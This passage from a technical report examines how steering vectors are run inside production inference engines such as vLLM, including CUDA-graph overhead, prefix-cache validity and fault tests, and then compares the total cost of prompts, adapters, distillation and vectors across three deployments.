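API customers pay the host's price instead, which for tuned Gemini 3 models on Google Cloud includes the 50% surcharge. Batches that mix adapters may explain part of the surcharge, since each step on Mistral 7B took more than twice as long with 128 adapters as with eight. Google doesn't publish how it runs tuned models, so the surcharge may equally reflect idle capacity or what customers will pay.

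## Running steering vectors in a production inference engine

Adding a steering vector takes almost no arithmetic, but it can still slow generation substantially, depending on how the software does it. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) steered one layer of the reference model with several tools. Building the addition into the inference engine's compiled operations raised the time per token by 1.2%, while two popular research tools raised it by 154% and 443%. The engine must also keep cached prompts separate for requests that are steered differently, and mistakes are easy to miss because the model still answers fluently.

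### Why Python hooks slow an engine down

Most research code steers through hooks. A hook is a Python function that PyTorch, the library that runs most open models, calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook adds α*v* to the layer's output. This takes a few lines of code and works on almost any model.

Production engines avoid running Python between layers. Blum and colleagues describe two of their techniques that conflict with hooks:

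- **CUDA graphs.** A forward pass consists of hundreds of small GPU operations, and the CPU normally has to start each one. The engine instead records the whole sequence once for each of several batch sizes, then replays it without the CPU. Every replay uses the same array sizes and memory addresses as the recording.
- **Continuous batching.** The engine assembles a new batch for every pass. It puts tokens from all the requests into one array with a row per token, mixing prompts in prefill with answers in decode.

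Hooks don't run during a replay, because the GPU only repeats the recorded operations. A developer who relies on hooks has to run the model in eager mode, in which the CPU starts every operation. If a pass has 400 operations and each takes 20 microseconds to start, starting them all takes 8 milliseconds. An H100 can read the reference model's weights in 4.8 milliseconds, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the CPU.

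LoRA doesn't have this problem, because engines already support it. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) had to turn off CUDA graphs in vLLM when training with steering vectors, but kept them on when training with LoRA.

### What it costs to leave the engine

A developer could avoid these conflicts by serving the model with ordinary research code. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much slower this is by running Qwen3-8B on one H100 with 256 arithmetic problems and up to 256 tokens per answer. The table uses those speeds to estimate the cost of the reference workload's 300 million answer tokens a month, at $3 per GPU-hour.

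| Software | Tokens per second | GPU-hours a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, one request at a time | 24.1 | 3,458 | $10,373 |
| Hugging Face, batches of 32 | 653.5 | 128 | $383 |
| vLLM | 13,392.5 | 6.2 | $19 |

This comparison covers whole software paths, and none of the runs used steering. The costs also apply only when the GPU always has a full queue of requests.

Much of the difference comes from batch size. In a separate test of vLLM, Verma got 139.6 tokens per second with one request at a time and 3,377 with fixed batches of 32. At equal batch sizes, vLLM was therefore five to six times as fast as the Hugging Face code. The estimate is rough because the two tests may have used different prompts.

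*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered with hooks inside vLLM, which cut experiments from several hours to tens of minutes compared with the research tools TransformerLens and NNsight. That is fast enough for many experiments, but the hooks still reduce throughput, which would matter for a busy service.

### Systems that steer inside the engine

#### EasySteer

EasySteer wraps each of vLLM's layers in code that modifies the layer's output. A request can limit steering to certain layers, token positions or tokens, or to either the prefill or the decode phase.

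*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in a production inference engine, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000, a 48 GB workstation GPU. Steering all 28 layers reduced batch throughput by 12.3% for sequences of up to 128 tokens and by 6.5% for sequences of up to 2,048. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 21% and 16%, respectively.

Blum and colleagues found much larger losses. When they ran four methods in EasySteer's eager mode on the reference model, throughput was 56% to 82% lower than with vLLM using CUDA graphs. The different baselines probably explain much of the gap. The unsteered vLLM in the EasySteer test took nearly 15 milliseconds per token, although its GPU could read the small model's weights in about 4, which suggests that it was also running without CUDA graphs. Adding eager steering to an ordinary vLLM service should therefore cause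 losses closer to those Blum and colleagues measured. At full load, the service would need 2.3 to 5.6 times as many GPUs.

EasySteer has since gained a mode that runs simple, single-vector steering inside a CUDA graph, with overhead comparable to ORIGAMI's. More complex interventions split the graph into pieces with Python code in between, which reduces throughput by up to 39%.

#### ORIGAMI

ORIGAMI compiles steering into the CUDA graphs before the server starts. The developer writes a short script that specifies the layers, the operation and any condition for applying it. One example compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at later layers. Both the check and the addition run on the GPU as part of the graph.

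Blum and colleagues tested nine such programs under full load on models with up to 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. A cached system prompt of 1,000 tokens, read once per batch, was estimated earlier to increase GPU time by a similar 1.5%, so steering saves little compared with a well-cached prompt of that length. With six programs active at once, throughput on the reference model fell by 9.7%.

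An operator can switch a program off in microseconds, after which it adds no measurable overhead. Without this feature, the operator would have to restart vLLM, which took 28 seconds for the reference model and interrupted every request in progress.

Sparse autoencoders add more overhead if they have to run during the request. Encoding one layer's activations raised the time per token by 2.6% to 9.1%, and encoding five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%. A developer who only adds one feature's direction as a fixed vector avoids this overhead because the encoder doesn't have to run.

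#### vLLM Hook and vLLM-Lens

IBM first released its vLLM Hook plug-in in March 2026. Version 1, released in November, builds steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default and supports Python hooks only in eager mode. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the overhead as small but doesn't give a figure.

The UK AI Security Institute's plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, uses hooks and can spread a model over several servers. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM when recording activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. Recording, unlike steering, has to copy data off the GPU, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much steering slows inference.

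| System | How it steers | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Python hooks | 443% more time per token, one layer |
| NNsight | Python code in eager mode | 154% more time per token, one layer |
| EasySteer, eager mode | Wrapped layers | 56% to 82% less throughput |
| EasySteer, split graph | Python between graph pieces | Up to 39% less throughput |
| EasySteer, full graph | Inside the CUDA graph | Comparable to ORIGAMI |
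| ORIGAMI | Inside the CUDA graph | 1.2% more time per token, one layer |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Inside the CUDA graph by default | No figure |
| vLLM-Lens | Python hooks | About 20% slower when recording activations |

All the steering figures in the table come from Blum and colleagues, who built one of the competing systems. They found that EasySteer's full-graph mode performs about as well as their own system, which makes the comparison more credible.

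### Support without a plug-in

vLLM still needs a plug-in for steering. Ko and colleagues write in November 2026 that the current package doesn't support modifying activations.

Steering support is less certain in SGLang, the other widely used open-source engine. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes CUDA graphs that can pause for eager code. A steering operation could run during such a pause, but this is not a built-in steering feature. Blum and colleagues expect no fundamental obstacle to porting ORIGAMI to SGLang.

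Plug-ins also make upgrades harder, because they depend on parts of the engine that can change between versions. Blum and colleagues built ORIGAMI on vLLM 0.11.1, while vLLM Hook v1 requires the newer V2 model runner. A team may have to postpone an engine upgrade until its plug-in supports the new version.

If every request uses the same vector at the same strength, the developer may not need a plug-in. Adding α*v* after a layer has the same effect as adding a constant, called a bias, to the output of the layer's last matrix. If the engine's code for the model supports a bias there, the developer can store α*v* with the weights and serve the result as an ordinary model. CUDA graphs and prompt caching then work normally. The drawbacks are that the vector applies to every token and that each variant needs its own server.

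### A batch with a different vector for each request

Suppose a batch contains three requests. The vectors and strengths here are only examples.

| Request | Phase | Rows in the batch | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decode | 1 | Brevity vector, strength 4, layer 15 |
| B | Decode | 2 | None |
| C | Prefill of a 300-token question | 3 to 302 | Formality vector, strength 6, layer 20 |

vLLM-Lens handles such a batch as follows:

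1. Each request arrives with its own settings. According to the package page, *vLLM-lens*, these include the vector, the layers, the strength and the token positions.
2. The plug-in sends the vector to the process that controls each GPU.
3. During each pass, it reads the boundaries between requests (here 0, 1, 2 and 302) and the matching request IDs.
4. At layer 15 it adds four times the brevity vector to row 1. At layer 20 it adds six times the formality vector to the rows of request C that the position setting selects.

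The plug-in has to repeat the lookup for every pass. When request A generates its next token, it may be in row 40.

A CUDA graph needs a different design, because it has to perform the same operations on every replay. One solution is to keep a table *V* of vectors in GPU memory, with a vector of zeros as its first entry. Before each replay, the CPU fills in a vector number *k* and a strength α for every row *r* and layer *l*. The graph then computes:

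*h*ᵣ′ = *h*ᵣ + αᵣₗ *V*[*k*ᵣₗ]

Unsteered rows get the zero vector, so the operations never change, only the numbers in the lists.

ORIGAMI uses a simpler method, with one bit for each request and program that switches the program on or off. Serving 64 vectors would therefore need 64 programs or a custom operation that looks up the vector. vLLM Hook lets each request override the vector, strength and layers directly.

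Serving many steered variants together from a lookup table should take far fewer resources than serving many adapters. Sixty-four one-layer vectors for the reference model take up 0.5 MB, compared with 5.4 GB for 64 rank-16 adapters. The speed tests above applied the same few interventions to the whole batch, so they don't confirm the expected advantage.

#### Models split across GPUs

Inference engines often split large models by tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of every matrix. The GPUs add their partial results together, so each ends up with the same complete activation. The engine has to add the steering vector after this sum, on every GPU. If four GPUs each add it before the sum, the result contains the vector four times. If only one GPU adds it afterwards, the GPUs continue with different activations.

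vLLM-Lens steers on all the GPUs but records activations from only one, since the copies are identical. With pipeline parallelism, where each group of GPUs holds different layers, only the group with the chosen layer has to steer.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a multi-GPU system built with Microsoft's DeepSpeed instead of vLLM. The system steered models with up to 70 billion parameters on four A6000 GPUs. The paper's headline 41-fold speedup is for one method of recording activations over another, and doesn't apply to steering.

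They report 17 to 28.5 tokens per second, depending on the model, for one request at a time. These figures need checking because the table's caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The 70-billion-parameter model also appears faster than the 32-billion-parameter one, and its speed of 21 tokens per second is close to the limit of about 22 set by the GPUs' memory speed. ORIGAMI's tests on a 123-billion-parameter model are better evidence that steering can be fast on several GPUs.

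### When a cached prompt remains valid

*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that reusing a cached prefix gives the same answer as processing it again, provided the model stays fixed. Steering can violate this condition.

If the software adds a vector to a prompt token after layer 15 of the reference model, that token's keys and values change in layers 16 to 32. Later tokens attend to them in layer 16, so their own keys and values change from layer 17 upwards, even if the software doesn't steer those tokens. Cached keys and values remain valid in all layers for tokens before the first steered one, and in layers 1 to 15 for every token. Engines can't easily share only the lower layers, though, because each block of vLLM's cache covers all layers.

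| Tokens steered | What differently steered requests can share | Cache for the 1,000-token system prompt with 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Nothing | 8.4 GB |
| The question and the answer | The system prompt | 131 MB |
| The answer only | The system prompt and any repeated question | 131 MB |

vLLM stores and reuses the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, as *Fairway* (2026) describes. The system prompt fills 62 blocks and half of another, which also contains the start of the question. With steering from the question onwards, the engine therefore has to reprocess only eight tokens of the system prompt.

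If the software steers prompt tokens, the hash that identifies each cached block has to include the vector, strength, layers and positions, because a cache computed at strength 4 is wrong for strength 5. vLLM does the equivalent for LoRA adapters, but a steering plug-in has to implement it itself. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Customize prefix caching*, the cache is designed around token IDs and has no documented way to plug in custom logic. ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different programs for requests that share a cached prefix.

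Two simple workarounds are to turn off prefix caching or to start each variant's prompt with a different short label, which gives every later block a different hash. The label becomes part of the prompt, so it needs testing with the rest of it.

#### Steering only the answer

With answer-only steering, the first answer token is unsteered because its scores come from the last prompt token. Steering the last prompt token as well fixes this. The engine has to process that token anyway to get the scores, so only the last block of the prompt becomes specific to the vector.

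Follow-up questions cause a more serious problem, because the first answer becomes part of the next request's prompt. The answer's keys and values include the effect of steering if they are still in the cache, but if the engine has discarded them, it recomputes them as ordinary prompt tokens, without steering. The same conversation can continue differently depending on how busy the server is.

Recomputation can also happen within one answer, when the engine runs out of memory and temporarily drops a request. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* warns that vLLM recomputes its cache without the steering. A plug-in can prevent both problems by recording which positions it steered and steering them again. For follow-up questions, the developer could instead always recompute earlier answers without steering, which takes about 12 milliseconds of GPU time for a 300-token answer.

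#### Editing the cache

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored keys and values of one token position after prefill. Decoding then runs normally, with no steering operation, so the CUDA graphs can stay as they are. If the engine can copy the edited block alone, each variant needs only its own copy of that block, which takes up 2.1 MB on the reference model.

*Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the values. The model rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the paper describes arithmetic on rotated keys as destructive. Editing keys at a single chosen position may avoid some of this damage, but editing values alone is also worth trying.

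#### Effect on control

Evidence on how these choices affect control is indirect. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) replaced parts of a model's cache to trace behaviours that narrow fine-tuning had added. It located them at the system prompt, the tokens that mark the structure of a chat, and the last prompt token. If steering works through the same positions, steering only the answer would be weaker. Bao and colleagues' PrOSV shows that a vector can work when it is applied to a few prompt tokens and not to the answer.

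Neither result shows how much control the developer loses by leaving the prompt unsteered, and the loss probably varies between behaviours. The developer can test this by running the three-layer search twice, once steering all tokens and once steering only the answer, at about $5.40 per run. If the results are similar, answer-only steering is better because it keeps the shared cache.

### Faults that go unnoticed

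A steering fault rarely produces an error message. The model just behaves as if it were unsteered, or steered more strongly than intended. Comparing answers word for word is a poor way to detect these faults, because text can change for unrelated reasons. Verma found that switching the attention software within one engine changed the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

For a vector at a single layer, comparing activations is more reliable. The developer runs the same text with and without steering and reads the activations just after the point where the software adds the vector. Steering can't affect anything below that point, so the two activations should differ by exactly α*v*, apart from rounding. The measured strength is:

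(*h*′ − *h*) · *v* / (*v* · *v*)

If the intended strength is 4, a result of 0 means the vector is missing, and 8 means the software added it twice. Unsteered tokens should give 0. For generated text, the comparison is valid only up to the first token where the two answers differ.

This test can't detect cache faults, because the engine doesn't recompute activations for cached tokens. To find those faults, the developer can compare next-token scores computed using the cache with scores computed from an empty cache. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* checks both the most likely token and the largest difference between scores. Running the same comparison without steering shows how much difference to expect from rounding alone.

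| Fault | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The vector affects the wrong request | The software identifies requests by row instead of ID | Mix steered and unsteered requests, let some finish early, and measure the strength for each |
| The vector is too strong | A hook is installed twice, or several GPUs add the vector before the sum | Check for a multiple of the intended strength |
| GPUs hold different activations | Only one GPU adds the vector | Compare activations across the GPUs after the steered layer |
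| A steered request uses an unsteered cache | The hash leaves out the steering settings | Send a prompt unsteered, then steered, and compare the scores with those from an empty cache |
| An unsteered request uses a steered cache | The same | Repeat the cache test in the opposite order |
| Steering disappears during a long answer | The engine recomputed the cache without it | Reduce the cache size until the engine drops requests, then compare scores |
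| A new strength has no effect | The CUDA graph recorded the old value as a constant | Change the strength without restarting the server |
| Steering works only in some batches | One type of CUDA graph lacks the operation | Test decode-only batches and batches that include prefill |

The last test is necessary because vLLM chooses a graph mode for each batch. vLLM's *CUDA Graphs* distinguishes decode-only batches from those that include prefill.

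The tests take only minutes of GPU time, but someone has to write them and rerun them after every engine upgrade. If writing them takes two days at $100 an hour, the work costs $1,600, more than the $1,270 estimated earlier for a year of maintaining the vector.

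## Total cost worked through for three deployments

At one million requests a month, a prompt is the cheapest control in all three deployments below, mainly because it takes the least staff time. Adapters and vectors can cost less at much higher traffic, or when the server has to reprocess a long prompt for each request. They may also be worth paying for when no prompt reaches the required quality.

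### The formula and the break-even volume

Over a given period, a control costs:

total = *S* + *cN* + *mV* + *bK*

*S* is the setup cost, *c* is the running cost per request and *N* is the number of requests. Storing each of the *V* variants costs *m*. The base model changes *K* times, and rebuilding the control after each change costs *b*.

Suppose control 2 costs more to set up than control 1 but less to run. The totals are equal when:

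*N* = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

The break-even number of requests is the extra setup cost, plus any difference in storage or rebuilding costs, divided by the saving per request. The cases below use the earlier assumptions of $100 an hour for staff, $3 an hour for an H100 and two base-model changes a year.

### One behaviour on a closed model

On Claude Opus 5.5, a developer can't fine-tune or steer, so the prompt is the only option. Writing ten drafts takes 2.5 hours and reading the test answers takes two, and the tests cost about $25. With the 1,000-token reference prompt and 12 million requests, the first year costs:

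| Cost of the prompt | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $475 | $475 |
| Running | $2,400 | $48,000 |
| Rebuilding | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Total | $4,125 | $49,725 |

The questions and answers cost another $86,400. Anthropic offers a 50% batch discount for requests that can wait, which would save $43,200 on the questions and answers alone, far more than removing the cached prompt would.

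Caching also makes shortening a prompt less worthwhile. Suppose someone spends a day ($800) cutting a prompt from 3,000 tokens to 1,000. Without caching, this saves 0.8 cents per request and pays for itself after 100,000 requests. With caching, it takes two million requests.

Where a provider does offer fine-tuning, its surcharge can exceed the cost of the prompt. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the reference question and answer cost as much as 1,800 input tokens. Google's 50% surcharge on tuned Gemini 3 models then adds the cost of another 900 input tokens. Replacing an uncached prompt with fine-tuning saves money only if the prompt is longer than 900 tokens. If the prompt is cached at a tenth of the normal price, the threshold is 9,000 tokens.

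The choice of model affects total cost more than any of the differences above. At Anthropic's prices, the reference workload costs $190 a month on Claude Haiku 5.5 with a cached prompt, compared with $7,400 on Opus 5.5. A rented H100 costs $2,190 a month, so running the reference model on one instead of using Haiku would save money only above about 11.5 million requests a month, even before counting staff time. The developer has to test whether either small model is good enough for the task.

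### One permanent behaviour on the reference model

A developer with their own GPUs can keep the prompt, or replace it with either a steering vector stored as a bias or a merged adapter. Neither replacement noticeably adds to the running cost.

#### Prompt distillation

Prompt distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with one. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect requests like those the model will receive, for example 1,000 from the logs.
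2. Have the model answer each one with the long prompt in place.
3. Remove the prompt and train an adapter on the requests and answers.
4. Merge the adapter and test the model without the prompt.

Nobody has to write example answers. Generating the answers and training for three passes costs about 20 cents of GPU time for the reference model, and about $1.23 for Qwen3-8B at Thinking Machines' prices.

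Thinking Machines' tutorial *Prompt Distillation* applies the method to a prompt with detailed rules for identifying languages. The trained model labelled 10 of 12 new sentences correctly without the prompt. Its two errors were on the Turkish and Urdu sentences, and the prompted model had also mislabelled the training sentences in those languages. The tutorial recommends the method for prompts that contain rules rather than world knowledge. Its full recipe uses 2,100 sentences and four passes.

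A newer version trains on the student's own answers, where the student is the model that has to manage without the prompt. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write an answer *y* to a request *x*. A teacher model then reads the same answer with the prompt *c* in front. At each token, training reduces the gap between their predictions:

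loss = average over *t* of KL( student(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ teacher(· | *c*, *x*, *y* before *t*) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. So the student gets corrections for its own mistakes.

| Accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B | Medical questions | Safety classification |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 68.4% | 70.7% |
| With the prompt | 72.2% | 75.3% |
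| Distilled from the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| Distilled from the student's answers | 76.7% | 79.6% |

The distilled models beat the prompt, probably in part because they were trained on similar questions. Each test had about 500 questions, so the standard error is about two points, and the gap between the two versions of distillation may be due to chance. Training took 50 steps of 128 answers each. With the reference prompt and question, the GPU time would cost less than $3.

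Distillation can make later changes harder. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the original prompt back after distillation, and accuracy clearly fell in 8 of 14 configurations. For a developer who wants to add a rule, returning to the original weights and distilling the new prompt is therefore safer than restoring the old prompt with an extra line. Wang and colleagues also added a training term that keeps the answers with and without the prompt similar. In 12 of 14 configurations, this reduced the share of correct answers that the restored prompt turned into wrong ones.

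#### When dropping the prompt pays

Suppose distillation takes eight extra hours of staff time and $25 of compute and tests, for a total of $825. The first three rows below use the GPU times estimated earlier for the 1,000-token prompt. The last two assume a host that charges Thinking Machines' input prices for Qwen3-8B, which are $0.195 per million tokens, or $0.039 per million if cached.

| How the prompt is handled | Saving per million requests | Requests to recover $825 | Requests to recover $25 |
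|---|---|---|---|
| Own GPU, processed afresh | $44 | 19 million | 570,000 |
| Own GPU, cached but read for each request | $10 | 82 million | 2.5 million |
| Own GPU, cached and read once per batch | $0.50 | 1.7 billion | 50 million |
| Host, uncached | $195 | 4.2 million | 130,000 |
| Host, cached | $39 | 21 million | 640,000 |

If the server doesn't cache the prompt, distillation seems to recover its compute cost within weeks. Recovering the cost of staff time as well takes 19 months at one million requests a month, and the developer may well have changed the base model by then.

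The next table shows the first year at that traffic. It assumes 11 hours to set up the vector, eight of them for code. Each model change takes two hours longer and costs $25 more with the distilled adapter than with the prompt, because the developer has to fix the prompt and then distil it again.

| Control | Setup | Running | Rebuilding | First year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, cached and read once per batch | $475 | $6 | $1,250 | $1,730 |
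| Prompt, processed afresh | $475 | $527 | $1,250 | $2,250 |
| Vector stored as a bias | $1,140 | $0 | $1,270 | $2,410 |
| Distilled and merged adapter | $1,300 | $0 | $1,700 | $3,000 |

Several changes can reverse this order:

- **Traffic.** Distillation costs less than an uncached prompt in the first year above 29 million requests, or about 2.4 million a month.
- **Prompt length.** Prefilling a 10,000-token prompt takes about 470 milliseconds, so without caching distillation recovers its $825 after about two million requests. With a cache that the GPU reads once per batch, it still takes about 170 million.
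- **Staff time.** If a team already has the code and needs only one hour, the extra setup costs $125, and an uncached 1,000-token prompt justifies distillation after 2.8 million requests.
- **GPU use.** The running costs assume that the developer pays only for GPU time used. A dedicated GPU costs the same however short the requests are, so faster requests save nothing until they reduce the number of GPUs. One H100 can handle at most 28 million requests a month with an uncached prompt and 66 million without one. Between those volumes, distillation saves a whole GPU and pays for itself in under two weeks.
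- **Quality.** If each wrong answer costs $1 to put right, 44 extra wrong answers per million requests cancel the whole saving from removing an uncached prompt. A method that is slightly more accurate can be worth far more than its extra setup cost.

#### The 2022 claim that fine-tuning is cheaper

An early comparison strongly favoured training over prompting. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared a fine-tuned T0 with a prompted GPT-3. T0 has 11 billion parameters and was adapted by training small rescaling vectors. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was given a typical 41 examples in its prompt. Each prediction took 1.1 trillion operations with T0 and 1,400 trillion with GPT-3. Training took as much computation as about 20 GPT-3 predictions and cost about $2. T0 was also more accurate, at 72.4%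 against 66.6%.

The 1,300-fold difference in computation has two causes. GPT-3 needed about 32 times as many operations per token, partly because T0 uses only about half its parameters for each token. The examples also made GPT-3's input 40 times as long. On a single model of T0's size and type, removing the examples would have taken about 600 predictions, instead of 20, to save as much computation as training used.

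Liu and colleagues noted that caching the examples would cut GPT-3's computation by a factor of about 41. That removes nearly all of the difference in computation due to the prompt and leaves the difference between the models. Caching was less practical then because the caches were so large. Liu and colleagues calculated that 32 examples of 512 tokens would take 144 GB on GPT-3 with 32-bit numbers, whereas the reference model needs 2.1 GB for the same text. Their conclusion still applies when training lets a much smaller model do the job, or when the server can't reuse the prompt.

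### A thousand customer variants

In the third deployment, the reference model serves 1,000 customers, each with its own 1,000-token prompt and 1,000 requests a month. One-layer steering vectors for all the customers take up about 8 MB, compared with 84 GB for rank-16 adapters and 131 GB for cached prompts. The model leaves 64 GB free on an 80 GB GPU, which is too little to hold either all the adapters or all the cached prompts.

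At this traffic, the adapters and processed prompts don't all have to stay in GPU memory. Requests arrive about 23 times a minute, and the server can copy an adapter from main memory in under 2 milliseconds or process a prompt again in 41 milliseconds. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the adapters costs under $2 a month, while storing 1,000 fully fine-tuned copies would cost about $320.

The main cost besides the GPU is checking 1,000 variants. The estimate below assumes customers supply their own prompts and someone spends five minutes checking each variant after every build. A judge model also scores 100 answers per variant for 23 cents. Each adapter costs 20 cents to distil with settings the developer has already found. Each vector costs $2.80, including a search over eight strengths at a default layer. The code takes 40 hours for adapters and 56 for vectors, which need extra tests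 in the inference engine.

| Control | Building, checking and code | First year, 1 million requests a month | First year, 100 million requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, processed afresh | $25,700 | $52,000 (1 GPU) | $131,000 (4 GPUs) |
| Prompt with 900 shared tokens first, cached | $25,700 | $52,000 (1 GPU) | $78,000 (2 GPUs) |
| Adapter | $30,300 | $57,000 (1 GPU) | $109,000 (3 GPUs) |
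| Vector | $39,700 | $66,000 (1 GPU) | $92,000 (2 GPUs) |

Each total covers the first build and two rebuilds. The GPU counts assume steady traffic and leave no spare capacity. The adapter figures assume that decoding takes 2.2 times as long as it does without adapters, in line with measurements of vLLM with 128 adapters. With better software, the adapter deployment would need only two GPUs at the higher traffic, and its total would fall to $83,000.

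At one million requests a month, one GPU is enough for every method, so prompts cost the least. At 100 million, both steering vectors and adapters cost less than prompts that are entirely different for each customer. If most of the text is the same for every customer, putting that text first and caching it costs less than using vectors or adapters. With 10,000 tokens of unique text per customer, processing the prompts from scratch would take at least 20 GPUs and cost over $500,000 a year, so adapters or vectors would be far cheaper.

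If vectors don't work for 200 of the customers and each case takes an hour to fix, the repairs cost $20,000, which makes vectors more expensive than adapters at the higher traffic. The time spent checking affects the total even more. If each variant took an hour to check instead of five minutes, checking would cost $300,000 a year with any method.

In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) show that software can build such adapters from text with little manual work. They took 21 documents of instructions for a coding agent on particular jobs, generated example requests and answers from each, and trained one 24 MB adapter per document. In a test on one document, 64 examples worked better than 16, 32 or 128. At the earlier API price of $15 per million output tokens, 64 answers of up to 700 words would cost at most about 90 cents.

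Qwen3.6-27B completed 65 of 210 tasks with the adapters, 54 with the full documents and 59 with neither. These differences are small, and chance could explain much of them. The adapters also reduced the tokens used per step by 6.6% compared with the documents, but Zhang and Qi count tokens rather than dollars. If the documents are cached, the dollar saving could be much smaller.

Even automated training is too slow if the text changes with every request. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) call it impractical to distil each prompt separately, so in *Doc-to-LoRA* they generate the adapters with a hypernetwork. Ordinary distillation is fast enough for customer prompts that change a few times a year.

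### Comparison with published ratings

Ostermann and colleagues rate methods on several criteria, including the three below. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they regularly report a limitation or cost, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin.

| Method | Compute efficiency | Data efficiency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | + | + | + |
| LoRA | + | 0 | − |
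| Full fine-tuning | − | − | − |
| Steering by difference of means | + | + | 0 |
| Steering by trained vectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering by sparse dictionaries | − | − | 0 |

The ratings for prompting fit the three cases if the server caches the prompt or traffic is low. Otherwise the prompt's running cost can be high, which a single compute rating can't show.

The usability ratings are harder to reconcile with the cases. LoRA gets a minus because it requires training infrastructure and tuning, while steering gets a zero. But LoRA is usually easier for someone running a service, since hosted providers can train the adapter and vLLM can serve it without a plug-in. Ostermann and colleagues also write that steering tools are still less mature than those for LoRA, so the disagreement is mostly about whether usability includes serving.

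Trained vectors get a lower compute rating than LoRA, although by the earlier estimate they take slightly less computation to train. Full fine-tuning gets a minus, which fits very large models better than the reference model, where the run cost 15 cents. LoRA's zero for data seems too low for prompt distillation, where the prompted model writes the training answers. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and the ratings don't include staff time, which determines the result of most of the comparisons above.
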